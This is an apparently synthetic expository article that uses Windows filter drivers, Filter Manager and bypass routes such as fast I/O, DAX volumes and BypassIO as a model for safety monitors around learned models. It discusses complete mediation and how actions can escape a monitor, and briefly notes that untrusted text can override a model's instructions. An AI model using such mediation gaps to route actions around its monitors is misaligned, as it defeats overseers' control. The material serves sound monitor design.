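# Windows filter drivers as a model for layered safety monitors around a learned model

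## What are a Windows driver stack and a safety monitor?

A device driver is software that lets an operating system communicate with hardware, such as a keyboard or a disk. In Microsoft Windows, a device usually has several drivers stacked in layers, and a request to the device passes down through them in order. Software makers can add further layers, called filter drivers, which inspect requests and can change or refuse them.

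Similarly, engineers who let a machine-learning model steer a vehicle or operate a computer often want to add a simple check between the model and the world without changing the model. This check is called a safety monitor. Much has been written about Windows drivers and safety monitors separately, but nobody seems to have published a developed comparison of the two.

### Why Windows stacks its drivers

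Microsoft's *What is a driver?* defines a driver as any software that "observes or participates in" the communication between the operating system and a device. For example, when a program reads data from a device, it calls a function in the operating system, which calls a function in the driver. The driver contains the code specific to that hardware. It fetches the data and returns it to the operating system, which passes it to the program. The definition is broader than this example because many drivers never access hardware. Some convert a request from one format to another and pass it to the driver below, and others only record what passes through them.

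The driver stack is the ordered set of drivers that a request to one device passes through. Windows divides the work this way partly so that drivers can be reused. Keyboards differ in their electronics, but every keyboard reports keys going down and coming up, so Windows can keep the common part in one driver and the hardware-specific part in another. According to Microsoft's *Device configurations and layered drivers*, the system's own drivers had to make new drivers easy to develop, and layering lets developers reuse existing drivers for similar devices. Microsoft's *Layered Driver Architecture* explains that each layer also hides some hardware details from the layers above it.

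The other reason, which bears more directly on monitors, is extensibility. Microsoft Press' *Understanding the Windows I/O System*, a chapter of the handbook *Windows Internals*, gives as a design goal that people should be able to add a driver that modifies another driver's behaviour without changing that driver. A company can thus change how a disk behaves without the source code of the disk's driver or help from its developer.

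### The layers of a keyboard

An older keyboard with a PS/2 plug makes a convenient example, because its stack is short. Microsoft's *Standard Keyboard and Mouse Driver Stacks* (2012) lists these layers:

| Position | Driver | Kind | Job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Kbdclass | Upper filter | Handles what all keyboards have in common |
| Second | A vendor's driver, if there is one | Upper filter | Whatever the vendor wants to add |
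| Third | I8042prt | Function driver | Operates the keyboard controller |
| Bottom | Root bus driver | Bus driver | Reports to Windows that the keyboard is there |

In Microsoft's usage, a bus is anything to which other devices attach, and a bus driver detects and reports those devices. The function driver is a device's main driver and handles requests to read from, write to or control the device. According to Microsoft's *Device nodes and device stacks*, each device must have exactly one function driver and can have any number of filter drivers. A filter above the function driver is an upper filter, and one below it is a lower filter.

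A filter's position in the stack determines what data it receives. The vendor's filter in the table receives keystrokes after I8042prt collects them from the hardware and before Kbdclass queues them for the rest of Windows. It can delete, transform or insert data, according to Microsoft's *Configuration of keyboard and mouse class drivers*. So it could swap two keys, discard a key combination, or produce a keystroke that nobody typed.

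Lower filters sit closer to the hardware and usually adjust how it behaves. Microsoft's example is mouse acceleration, where the filter applies a nonlinear formula to mouse movements. Microsoft's *Enhanced Storage class driver* describes a lower filter for disks that lets other software manage the drive's built-in encryption and access control.

### Filters have many uses besides security

Microsoft defines filter drivers as optional drivers that "add value to or modify the behavior of a device". Security checking is one of many uses. Microsoft's examples include an upper filter that could perform security checks on a keyboard, as well as mouse acceleration and a filter that carries out a device's power policy.

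The mix is similar for file system filters, which sit above a file system such as NTFS and see operations on files. Strictly speaking, they are not device drivers, and they can only be upper filters. Microsoft's *About file system filter drivers* lists antivirus tools, encryption, backup, compression and moving data between cheap and expensive storage. It adds that "filter" can mean "log, observe, modify, or even prevent". The antivirus tool is the closest of these to a safety monitor. According to OSR, a firm that specialises in Windows driver development, the filter suspends a request to open a file while a scanner examines the file, then cancels the request or lets it continue.

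Filter drivers are optional by design, but some devices depend on them. Windows receives keyboard input through Kbdclass, which counts as an upper filter. A PS/2 pointing device that reports absolute positions, such as a drawing tablet, also needs an upper filter to work. A stack with no filters is still valid, and Microsoft's definition doesn't give a security filter a higher status than a backup tool's filter.

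Filters also have drawbacks. Microsoft's *Types of WDM Drivers* warns that a design requiring many of them will not perform optimally. Mistakes in filters can also be serious, because many run in kernel mode, the privileged mode in which the core of the operating system runs. For example, a filter driver can correct the code when a keyboard sends the wrong one for a key, but according to Microsoft, writing the driver is tedious and an error in it can cause severe problems. Windows 2000 therefore introduced a simple lookup table for the purpose.

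### Two learned models

A learned model is a component whose behaviour comes from training. Programmers write the training procedure, but the finished model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read those numbers as a list of rules. Testing shows how the model behaves on the inputs the testers tried.

A neural controller that drives a vehicle takes in camera images, the vehicle's speed and other sensor readings many times a second, and outputs a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting. The vehicle responds within a fraction of a second, and nobody can undo the movement.

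The other is a language-model agent that runs commands on a computer. A person gives it a task, such as repairing a program that crashes. The model only generates text, but some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests for the surrounding software to run a command, edit a file or send an email. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then generates its next request.

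Blocking an action has different effects in these cases. If the software blocks an outgoing email, the email stays unsent and the agent can try something else. If a steering command is blocked at 70 miles an hour, the vehicle keeps moving and still needs a steering angle.

### What a monitor is, and why one might want it

A monitor is a component outside the learned model that checks the model's inputs or actions. Unless stated otherwise, its rules are fixed, meaning that a person wrote them and training does not change them. A veto monitor can only allow or refuse an action, while a rewriting monitor can replace it with another. A rewriting monitor is the more natural choice for the vehicle.

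Fixed rules are attractive because people can read them, test them and sometimes prove things about them. If the vehicle travels at speed *v* and its brakes can slow it at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. A rewriting monitor could add a margin for delay to this distance, and replace the controller's command with full braking when the gap to the nearest obstacle ahead is smaller than the total.

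An engineer can check that rule on paper. It comes with a proof that the vehicle stops short of a stationary obstacle whatever the neural network outputs, provided the sensors measure the gap correctly and the brakes work as well as the formula assumes. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the 25 metres become 50. The rule also does nothing about a vehicle on the wrong side of the road, because nobody included that case.

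For software agents, *ConfGuard* (2026) calls a deterministic policy outside the model the "dominant defense pattern".

*ConfGuard* is a monitor for agents that plan machinery maintenance. It checks whether a value in a tool call is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. Most monitors for agents check other things, such as where a piece of data came from and which tool may receive it.

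*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the basic cycle of a safety monitor. The monitor holds back each tool call *t* that the agent proposes and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where *s* is the current state of the agent's environment, limited to what is relevant to the monitor's policy, and Δ is a function describing the effects of tool calls. It then applies the policy Π, which maps every state to Allow or Block. If Π(*s′*) is Block, the call never runs, the state stays at *s*, and the agent receives an explanation that it can use to try another way. In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the agent proposes sending an email to an outside address, the email's labels match a rule that denies it, and the monitor stops the email before it leaves.

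*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) treats the monitor as a deterministic function and proves that the actions it allows satisfy a written contract, whatever actions the agent proposes. The proof assumes that the relevant actions reach the monitor and that the monitor receives a correct description of each one, but it assumes nothing about how the language model behaves.

Those assumptions are demanding, and the second is especially hard to meet for an agent that types commands into a terminal, because the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Tether* (2026) criticizes earlier monitors for assuming that tool calls have known meanings and explicit targets. In its own design, one component infers what a command would do, and a separate component applies the policy, which the developers wrote in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Proofs about the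 policy do not correct errors in the first component's inferences.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains why writing the rules into the model's instructions is no substitute for a safety monitor. The model receives its instructions in the same input as the untrusted data they should control, such as a web page the agent has just read, and text in that data can override the instructions. Using a second language model as the monitor leaves part of the problem in place, because that model also reads text the agent controls.

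### The reference monitor

The works on agents borrow the term "reference monitor" from computer security, where it has a stricter meaning than "monitor". *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, introduced the term to a wide audience. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a user with legitimate access could write a program to take control of the machine. A reference monitor checks every attempt a program makes to use another program, data or a device, and compares it with a list of what the program's user may do.

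Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the check, its results are worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

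*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) applies "always" to the operating system itself and uses "small enough" to mean that someone could prove the mechanism correct.

Anderson's example of a failure involves input and output. On the HIS 635 computer, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read from or write to a device, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that register's check switched off, so the check did not always apply. GCOS III did not qualify as the checking mechanism either. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had broken into it, so it was not tamper-proof.

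Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave the invocation requirement its usual name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. For a monitor around a learned model, complete mediation means that the monitor checks every relevant action.

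Gaps in mediation can go unnoticed for years because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, normal use seldom exercises an improper path. They therefore argue for small, simple mechanisms that people can inspect line by line. The same reasoning applies to an agent's monitor, since a long record of correctly blocked commands is no evidence about commands that never reached it.

Anderson also wrote that unless a system is designed to be secure from the start, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Filter drivers exist so that people can add things to a finished system, and a monitor around a trained model is usually an addition too. Which properties of the driver stack carry over to monitors around a learned model, and do they include the ones a reference monitor needs?

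## How does a filter driver intercept a request?

A filter driver intercepts requests by sitting in the driver stack they pass through. Windows has no separate step for deciding which requests need checking, so a filter receives every request that comes down the stack to its position. Whether a filter could serve as a reference monitor depends partly on how it gets into the stack and how requests travel from there.

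### Down the stack and back up

Each driver in a stack has a device object, a data structure that marks its place. A filter joins the stack by creating a device object and attaching it with the function documented in Microsoft's *IoAttachDeviceToDeviceStack function (wdm.h)*. This function places the new object above the current highest one and returns a pointer to the object underneath, which the filter uses to pass requests to the next driver. The function has no way to check whether the drivers are in the right order.

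For ordinary devices, Windows sets the order of drivers when it builds the device stack. According to OSR, a developer who wants to filter every disk or CD-ROM drive installs the filter driver and adds an UpperFilters or LowerFilters entry to the Windows registry. Windows then attaches the filter above or below the function driver, respectively.

When a program asks to read or write something, a part of Windows called the I/O manager describes the request in an I/O request packet, or IRP. The packet contains a "stack location" for each driver, which holds the parameters meant for that driver. Microsoft's *Passing IRPs down the Driver Stack* and Microsoft's *How Completion Processing Is Performed* describe the journey:

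1. The I/O manager hands the IRP to the driver at the top of the stack.
2. That driver reads its own stack location and checks that the parameters are valid.
3. If the driver can deal with the request alone, it completes it. This means that it sets a final status, such as success or "access denied", and the IRP goes no further down.
4. Otherwise, it prepares the stack location for the driver below. It can also register a completion routine, a function that Windows will run when the lower drivers have finished.
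5. It calls the driver below, which goes through the same steps.
6. Once a driver completes the request, Windows runs the completion routines, starting with the lowest driver's and working upwards. It then copies the final status, and any data, to the program.

A driver can change some of the request's parameters before it calls the next driver. For example, if a disk can transfer only a limited amount at a time, a driver above it can send a large request down in parts, using its completion routine to start each new part. A completion routine can also stop the request on its way back up by returning a particular status code. When the driver is ready, it has Windows resume with the completion routine of the driver above.

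One request often crosses several stacks. In OSR's example, a request to read a file enters at the top of the file system's stack and, after reaching the bottom, can continue through the stacks for the volume, the disk and the storage adapter. On a fresh installation of Windows 10 version 1703, such a request passes through eight drivers before it reaches the adapter. The information a filter receives depends on its stack. A filter in the file system's stack receives operations on files, but by the time a request reaches the volume's stack, it has become an operation on the volume and no longer includes a file name.

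### What a filter may do with a request

| Action | What the filter does | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Sends the request on unchanged | The next driver receives it |
| Change | Alters the parameters or data, then sends the request on | Lower drivers act on the altered version |
| Hold | Keeps the request pending | The request waits until the filter resumes or completes it |
| Complete | Answers the request itself | Lower drivers never receive it |
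| Fail | Answers with an error | Lower drivers never receive it, and the program gets the error |
| Inspect the result | Reads or alters what the lower drivers returned | Drivers above get whatever the filter leaves |

A filter driver fails a request the same way it completes one, except that it returns an error status. It can therefore refuse a write with an error, or report success for a write that never reached the disk. The program can't tell from the status alone whether a reported success is real. In the terms used for learned models, one filter can be a veto monitor for some requests and a rewriting monitor for others.

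A filter can hold a request while a slow check such as a virus scan runs, but it then depends on the service that does the check. OSR warns developers to plan for the service entering an infinite loop, which would hang the user's operation forever.

A filter must let a few kinds of request succeed. When a program has finished with a file, Windows sends cleanup and close requests. Microsoft's *Filtering I/O Operations in a Minifilter Driver* forbids filters from failing these requests, though a filter may delay them or complete them successfully. So a security filter can stop a program from opening a file, but it can't force the program to keep one open.

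### The older file system filters

Device filters now have a framework that does much of the routine work, but file system filters originally had none. Each one attached its own device object to the file system's stack and handled everything that arrived there. Windows still supports these "legacy" filters, but Microsoft designed a replacement because of their faults.

One problem with legacy filters was their order. A legacy filter can only attach at the top of a running stack, so its position depends on when it loads. Windows sorts drivers into groups that load one after another, but the architecture didn't define how to layer several filters. According to OSR, developers could only choose a suitable group and hope their filter loaded in the right position.

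Removing a filter was no easier. A filter can't safely detach from a stack in use, because other drivers may hold pointers to it or be waiting for it to return. The only proper way to remove it is to tear down the stack and rebuild it. For the volume that contains Windows, that means restarting the computer.

A legacy filter also has to handle every type of request that the drivers below it support, even if its developer only cares about reads. Microsoft's *Passing the IRP Down to Lower-Level Drivers* says that a filter must forward requests it doesn't recognise instead of failing them. It gives the example of a file system filter that fails Plug and Play requests, which Windows uses to manage devices. This can stop the computer from hibernating, even though file system filters have no role in power management. The rule is awkward for a security mechanism, because the cautious policy of refusing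 whatever it doesn't understand can break the operating system. Each developer also has to write code to forward fast I/O, a shortcut that uses direct function calls instead of IRPs.

A filter can also receive re-entrant requests, which arrive while it is still waiting for an earlier request to finish. When a program reads a file, the file system requests the contents from the Cache Manager, the part of Windows that keeps recently used file data in memory. If the contents aren't in memory, the Cache Manager sends a new read request to the top of the same stack. A filter that has just passed the first read down then receives a second one from the same thread.

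Filters can make this worse by sending their own requests. An antivirus filter may hold a program's read until it has scanned the file, but it has to read the file to scan it. In the legacy model, the filter's own read also starts at the top of the stack and comes back to the filter. If the filter holds that read too, neither the read nor the scan can finish. The filter therefore has to recognise its own reads and let them through.

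Long chains of drivers could also crash the computer. Drivers pass a request along by calling one another directly, so when A calls B and B calls C, A and B have not finished. Their local data stays in the kernel stack, a fixed block of memory for a thread's unfinished function calls, which is separate from the driver stack. Microsoft's *How do I keep my driver from running out of kernel-mode stack?* gives the kernel stack's size as 12 kilobytes on x86 machines and 24 on x64. Eight drivers sharing 12 kilobytes equally would have 1.5 kilobytes each, and a re-entrant request calls some of the same drivers again. When the space runs out, Windows crashes. OSR recalls that this was "not at all uncommon" on computers with several legacy filters.

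Old versions of Microsoft's driver development kit included a sample filter that only attached itself and forwarded everything unchanged, yet OSR counted about 6,800 lines of code in it. A second sample, which also looked up file names and logged activity to a console program, had 16,200 lines, not counting the console program. OSR says people blamed file system filters for a large percentage of Windows crashes, and it puts much of the fault on the driver model that developers had to work with.

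### Filter Manager

Microsoft introduced Filter Manager with Windows XP Service Pack 2 to handle the difficult work of attaching to the stack and forwarding requests for other filters. Filter Manager is itself a legacy filter, and the filters that plug into it are called minifilters.

When a minifilter registers with Filter Manager, it lists the types of operation it handles, such as opening, reading or writing a file. For each type, it can supply a pre-operation callback for Filter Manager to call before the operation, a post-operation callback to call afterwards, or both. The pre-operation callback replaces the code that receives an IRP in a legacy filter, and the post-operation callback replaces the completion routine. Filter Manager presents IRPs and fast I/O to the minifilter in the same format, and it doesn't call the minifilter for types missing from the list.

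The order of calls depends on altitude, a number that belongs to each minifilter. On the way to the file system, Filter Manager calls the minifilter with the highest altitude first. Microsoft's *Load order groups and altitudes for minifilter drivers* gives a range for each kind of filter:

| Kind of filter | Altitude range |
| --- | --- |
| Activity monitor | 360000–389999 |
| Antivirus | 320000–329999 |
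| Compression | 160000–169999 |
| Encryption | 140000–149999 |

Microsoft assigns whole-number altitudes. Altitudes can have any number of decimal places, so a company that holds 325000 can put more filters at 325000.3 and 325000.7 without requesting new numbers. Antivirus filters have higher altitudes than encryption filters because, as OSR explains, a virus scanner needs the decrypted contents of a file.

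Filter Manager also changes how filters use the kernel stack. Suppose *n* filters need *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ bytes of it. In the legacy model each filter calls the next, so they occupy *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ bytes by the time the request reaches the file system. Filter Manager calls each minifilter only after the previous one has returned, so stack use during the callbacks peaks at the largest single *s* plus Filter Manager's own share. When the request reaches the file system, all the callbacks have returned and only Filter Manager's share remains.

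Minifilters also made re-entrant requests easier to handle. According to Microsoft's *I/O Requests Generated by the Minifilter Driver*, a request that a minifilter generates goes only to the filters below it and to the file system. The antivirus filter can therefore read a file without receiving its own read request. But the filters above it don't receive that request either, so a logging filter at a higher altitude has no record of it.

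Minifilters can load and unload while Windows is running, if their developers allow it. A simple sample minifilter is about 900 lines long, and OSR notes that most of those lines are comments.

### A file write through three filters

Suppose a volume has three minifilters: a logging filter (A) at altitude 370000, an antivirus filter (B) at 325000 and an encryption filter (C) at 145000. All three have registered callbacks that run before and after writes. A program now saves part of a document. Assume for now that it opened the file with caching turned off.

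1. The program calls the Windows function WriteFile. The I/O manager creates a write IRP, which reaches Filter Manager in the file system's stack.
2. Filter Manager calls A, which records the file, the position and the length of the write.
3. Filter Manager calls B, which examines the data and lets the write continue.
4. Filter Manager calls C, which encrypts a copy of the data and substitutes it for the original.
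5. Filter Manager forwards the request to the file system, which passes it on towards the disk. The disk stores the encrypted data.
6. The result comes back, and Filter Manager calls C, which frees the memory that held the encrypted copy.
7. Filter Manager calls B, which notes that the file has changed since its last full scan.
8. Filter Manager calls A, which records whether the write succeeded. The program then gets its answer.

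A request passes through the minifilters in the order A, B, C on the way down and C, B, A on the way back, as Microsoft's *Filter Manager Concepts* describes for any three minifilters. The reversal matters more when a program reads the file, because the data comes up from the disk encrypted. C decrypts it after the read, so B and then A receive plain text.

If B finds a virus at step 3, it sets an error status and completes the request. According to Microsoft's *Completing an I/O Operation in a Preoperation Callback Routine*, Filter Manager then doesn't send the request to C or the file system, and it doesn't call B's own post-operation callback. It does call A's, because A is above B, so the log shows that the write failed.

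Most writes go through the cache, and their data can come down the stack twice. The program's write goes as far as the cache in memory, and Windows reports success. Later, the Cache Manager sends the data to the disk in a second request, called a paging write, which passes the filters again. *2K Filter Driver Encrypted Data Written Twice* (2002), a mailing list discussion among file system developers, advises a developer with this problem to encrypt only paging writes and writes that skip the cache, and never to leave encrypted data in the cache. *Encryption and decryption using minifilter driver for big files*, a forum post, explains that cached pages have to stay readable because Windows shares them with programs that map the file into their own memory. In the example, C should leave the data unchanged the first time and encrypt it the second time.

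A log of requests can therefore differ from what programs did. Microsoft's *Why am I seeing two WRITE requests at the same offset* (2022) describes a customer whose program wrote 61,440 bytes once, while the log showed two writes of that length at the same position. The file was compressed, so NTFS put the data in the cache and then flushed it, which produced a second request. Only one write went to the physical drive.

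### What Filter Manager left unsolved

Microsoft had to design Filter Manager without radically changing the underlying file system architecture. Minifilters are easier to write than earlier filter drivers, but the operations they receive are just as complicated.

OSR uses file deletion as an example. Windows programs call a function named DeleteFile, but file systems have no delete operation, so the call becomes a request to set information about the file. There are more than seventy kinds of this information, and two of them concern deletion. The request only marks the file to be deleted when it closes, and another program can remove the mark before then. Filter Manager delivers all these requests correctly, but a developer who wants to block deletions still has to know how they work. OSR judges that passive monitoring is easy to write and that anything more ambitious can quickly become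 complex. An encryption filter, which shows programs different data from what is on the disk, is about as hard to write as a file system.

The data in a request can also change while a filter is inspecting it, because other software may have access to the same memory. OSR therefore tells developers to make a private copy before relying on the contents. If an antivirus filter scans the original and then passes it on, the data it passes on may differ from what it scanned.

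Legacy filters can still disrupt the order. In *Understanding File System Minifilter and Legacy Filter Load Order*, Jeng describes a case from Microsoft's support work on Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2. A computer had two legacy filters, one for encryption and one for antivirus, and an antivirus minifilter at altitude 328000. Filter Manager loaded first, and the two legacy filters attached above it. When the minifilter loaded, it should have gone between them, but Filter Manager is also a legacy filter and can only attach at the top, so it placed the minifilter at Filter Manager's existing position at the bottom. This put the minifilter below the encryption filter, where the data may already be encrypted, even though the minifilter's altitude was far higher.

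This was the intended behaviour, given how attachment works. Jeng's remedy was a dummy minifilter at altitude 160030. It loaded after the encryption filter and before the legacy antivirus filter, which forced Filter Manager to attach a second time at the right place. Since Windows 10 version 1607, administrators have been able to block legacy filters, but Microsoft's *Blocking legacy file system filter drivers* lists allowing them as the default.

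### What Windows guarantees to a filter

A minifilter receives a file system request only if it has registered for that type of request, it is attached to the volume concerned, and the request travels down the stack as far as the minifilter's altitude. Complete mediation would require all three conditions to hold for every action that matters.

The developer chooses which operations a minifilter intercepts. Microsoft's *Writing Preoperation and Postoperation Callback Routines* states that a minifilter receives only the operations for which it registered a callback. A filter registered only for writes gets no call when a program renames a file or marks it for deletion. Microsoft's *Registering Preoperation and Postoperation Callback Routines* describes how a minifilter can also ignore cached or paging reads and writes. An encryption filter can ignore cached writes because it has no work to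 do on them, but a filter meant to catch every change to a file would miss some if it ignored paging writes.

Filters attach to each volume separately, and requests may still go through if one is missing. Windows Server 2008 had a minifilter that prevented users from saving forbidden kinds of file. It failed open: users could save those files if it didn't load or attach properly, according to Microsoft's *File Screening Minifilter Driver Integrity*. Administrators can also leave filters out on purpose. On a Dev Drive, a type of volume for software developers, antivirus filters attach by default, but Microsoft notes that a local administrator can remove them unless the organisation's policy prevents it.

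A request's route is the hardest part to be sure of, because no single filter controls it. A higher filter may complete a request before lower filters receive it, or change it before passing it on. A lower filter may generate its own requests, which the filters above it don't receive. Some operations take other routes through Windows and never pass down the stack as ordinary requests.

A post-operation callback normally means that the layers below have finished, except when a minifilter is detaching from a volume. Microsoft's *Performing Completion Processing for an I/O Operation* explains that Filter Manager then makes the outstanding callbacks without waiting for the operations to finish, and sets a flag to indicate this. When the flag is set, the minifilter should only free its memory and return. A logging filter that did not check the flag could record a result for a write that was still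 under way.

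## Which requests in Windows go around the filters?

Microsoft's driver documentation describes several bypass paths in Windows, which let a request take effect without passing through some or all of the filters. Microsoft built these paths to save time or prevent deadlocks. They differ in how much information the bypassed filters can still get about the request.

### Fast I/O

When a program reads a file whose contents are already in the cache, the file system only has to copy them into the program's memory. OSR explains that many IRPs were built only for this copy, so building them was wasted work. Fast I/O lets the I/O manager call a copying routine directly. According to Microsoft's *IRPs are different from fast I/O*, the I/O manager tries the fast routine first when a program waits for its read or write to finish. If the routine returns FALSE, the I/O manager builds an IRP instead.

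Fast I/O doesn't use an IRP, but it can still pass through the file system's filters. The I/O manager calls the fast I/O routine of the driver at the top of the stack, which is a filter if one has attached. A legacy filter that provides no fast I/O routines disables fast I/O for the whole stack. One that forwards the calls without examining them misses every read and write made through fast I/O. Minifilters receive fast I/O through Filter Manager if they have registered for the operation.

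Filters in the lower stacks are in a worse position to intercept requests. Storage drivers don't use fast I/O, so a filter in the disk's stack receives nothing when a read comes from the cache.

A minifilter can also disallow fast I/O without blocking the operation itself. Microsoft's *Disallowing a fast I/O operation in a preoperation callback routine* describes a return code for this. When a minifilter returns this code, Filter Manager stops the fast I/O call, and the I/O manager may send the same operation again as an IRP.

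### Locking callbacks

Filters above the file system don't receive certain locking calls from the Cache Manager and the Memory Manager, which controls how programs use memory. These managers sometimes need to lock a file, for example before writing part of it to disk. If they and the file system took locks in different orders, each could end up waiting for a lock that another one held, so Windows has special routines for acquiring the file system's locks in advance. These routines are in the same table as the fast I/O routines, but Windows sends the calls straight to the file system.

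One of these calls happens when a program maps a file into memory, and a security filter may need to be notified of it. Mapping makes the file's contents appear as a range of the program's own memory, so the program can change them with ordinary processor instructions without sending a write request. On an ordinary volume, the changes reach the filters later as paging writes.

To close this gap, Windows XP let filters register callbacks that run before and after these operations. Filter Manager presents the operations to minifilters in the same format as other requests. Microsoft's *FS_FILTER_CALLBACKS structure (ntifs.h)* lists the operations, which include mapping a file and flushing the cache. The list also includes looking up a file's information by name without opening the file, which a filter that handled only opens would miss.

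A filter has little power to refuse these operations. If it returns an error when a lock is released, Windows ignores the error. Microsoft also warns that repeatedly failing lock requests can bring the system to a halt. For mapping, Microsoft's *FLT_PARAMETERS for IRP_MJ_ACQUIRE_FOR_SECTION_SYNCHRONIZATION union* permits a failure when there isn't enough memory and lists no other reason. A filter can keep a program away from a file more effectively by refusing the earlier request to open it.

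### Requests that minifilters issue

A minifilter's own requests go only to the filters below it and the file system, which is how an antivirus filter avoids blocking its own reads. Microsoft's *FltReissueSynchronousIo function (fltkernel.h)* notes that when a minifilter sends an existing request again, the filters above it don't receive the reissued request. A minifilter can also send requests from its instance on another volume, so a request to one volume can cause activity on a second.

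As a result, no single altitude gives a complete view. Moving a logging filter from the top of the stack to the bottom would let it record an antivirus filter's reads, but it would miss any request that a higher filter refused. Below an encryption filter, it would also receive encrypted data. Filter Manager allows several instances of a minifilter in the same stack, so a developer could put the logging filter at both ends and compare the records.

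### Direct-access volumes

Persistent memory is storage that fits into a computer's memory slots and keeps its contents without power. It is so fast that the software a request passes through to reach it accounts for much of the request's total time. *Storage Class Memory in Windows* (Christiansen, 2016), a presentation by a Microsoft development lead, says that "System software is in the way!"

Microsoft's solution was the direct access (DAX) volume. When a program maps a file on a DAX volume, the file system and storage drivers work out where the file is in physical memory, and the Memory Manager maps those addresses into the program. The program then reads and writes the storage device directly. *Accelerating SQL Server with Persistent Memory* (Prewitt, 2017) reports that a single thread making small random writes to the same kind of memory completed about 187,000 writes a second through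 the ordinary storage interface and 1.67 million with direct access.

Once a file is mapped, there are no paging reads or writes for a filter to intercept. The file system can't detect when the program changes the data either, so it updates the modification time when the program creates a writable mapping, whether or not the program changes anything afterwards.

The effect depends on the filter. According to Christiansen, antivirus filters are not affected much because they scan files when they are opened and closed, although they need a new way to detect changes. Encryption and compression filters cannot transform the data in a mapped file. Replication filters, which copy changes to another place, have trouble detecting that a file has changed, let alone which part.

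Programs still open and close files on these volumes, and reads and writes that skip the cache still go down the storage stack. But legacy filters don't receive those requests either. Microsoft's *Advantages of the Filter Manager Model* says that legacy filters cannot attach to DAX volumes. A minifilter can attach only if its developer has set a flag declaring support, as OSR explains. Without the flag, Windows doesn't attach the minifilter, and the volume works without it.

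Whoever formats the volume chooses between direct access and "block mode", which uses the same hardware but sends every request through the storage stack. Block mode works with existing filters but loses most of the speed of direct access.

### BypassIO

BypassIO, which Microsoft introduced in Windows 11, is the clearest case of a route designed to avoid filters. Modern games load large amounts of data while they run, and passing each read through every driver uses processor time. Microsoft's *About BypassIO* describes a shorter route from the I/O manager to NTFS, then to the disk driver and the storage device's driver.

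A program enables BypassIO for one file handle, its reference to an open file. Other handles to the same file are unaffected. The first version covered only reads that skip the cache, on NTFS volumes on NVMe drives (a common kind of fast solid-state drive), so writes still took the ordinary route.

Sometimes the file system's filters support the bypass but the drivers further down don't. Windows then uses partial BypassIO:

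| Route of the read | File system filters | Volume filters | Storage filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Receive it | Receive it | Receive it |
| Partial BypassIO | Skipped | Receive it | Receive it |
| Full BypassIO | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |

Partial BypassIO confused developers at first. In the reply *Bypass i/o support query APIs*, Buches, a Microsoft file system developer, acknowledged that the documentation didn't explain it well and that the diagnostic tool had been little help.

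Filters don't receive these reads, but they have a say beforehand. Microsoft's *Supporting BypassIO operations* sets out the protocol:

1. The program opens the file in the ordinary way, then sends a request to enable BypassIO on the handle.
2. Every minifilter attached to the volume must have declared that it supports BypassIO. If one has not, the request fails and reads take the ordinary route.
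3. The request goes down the stack. Each minifilter either forwards it or vetoes it for that file.
4. The file system applies its own vetoes, for example to compressed files and to everything on a DAX volume. It also checks with the volume and storage drivers.
5. On the way back up, each minifilter can find out whether all the drivers below it support the bypass.

A veto has to include an error code and a written reason. Microsoft's *FltVetoBypassIo* states that the veto function returns an error if either is missing and records each veto in an event log with the filter's name. The vetoing filter then completes the request with a success status, so the program has to read the attached result to detect the refusal.

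Declaring support for BypassIO means that the developer has prepared the filter to handle these requests, but the filter can still veto them. Microsoft tells developers whose filters can never work with BypassIO to declare support anyway and veto every request, so that the user gets a specific reason for the refusal. A filter that doesn't declare support blocks BypassIO for the whole volume, even if it attaches while BypassIO is already in use.

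BypassIO's rule is stricter than the one for DAX volumes, where Windows leaves out any filter that hasn't declared support. A DAX volume therefore runs without an old security filter, while under BypassIO the filter keeps receiving reads and the game loads more slowly. Windows 8 already had filters declare support for offloaded copies, in which the storage hardware moves data without sending it through the computer. Microsoft's *Windows Offloaded Data Transfers Overview* says antivirus and encryption filters need to opt in to these too.

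### When a filter changes its answer

A filter may approve BypassIO for a file and later have a reason to stop it. Microsoft's example is an encryption filter that approves the bypass for an unencrypted file, then receives a request to encrypt the file. If reads continued to skip the filter, programs would receive encrypted data.

The filter first checks whether BypassIO is active on the file. If so, it sends a pause request, and the file system finishes any bypassed reads in progress before it replies. The filter can then encrypt the file safely. It must also veto later attempts to enable BypassIO on that file.

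If someone later decrypts the file, the filter sends a resume request. The file system then sends a query down the whole stack and resumes the bypass only if no filter blocks it.

Windows also suspends the bypass automatically when a bypassed read could return old data. If a second program opens the same file and uses the cache, the newest version may be in memory and not yet on the disk. Reads on the first handle then take the ordinary route until the second handle closes and the cached copy is gone.

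### Pressure to allow the bypass

The protocol gives every filter a veto, but Microsoft urges developers to use it as little as possible because each veto slows games down. Minifilters that handle neither reads nor writes automatically count as supporting BypassIO, which is reasonable because they wouldn't have received the reads anyway.

Users can run `fsutil bypassio state` to see the first driver that blocks a bypass and why. In one of Microsoft's examples, the command names wof.sys, a minifilter that has not opted in. In another, it reports partial support because BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, is on.

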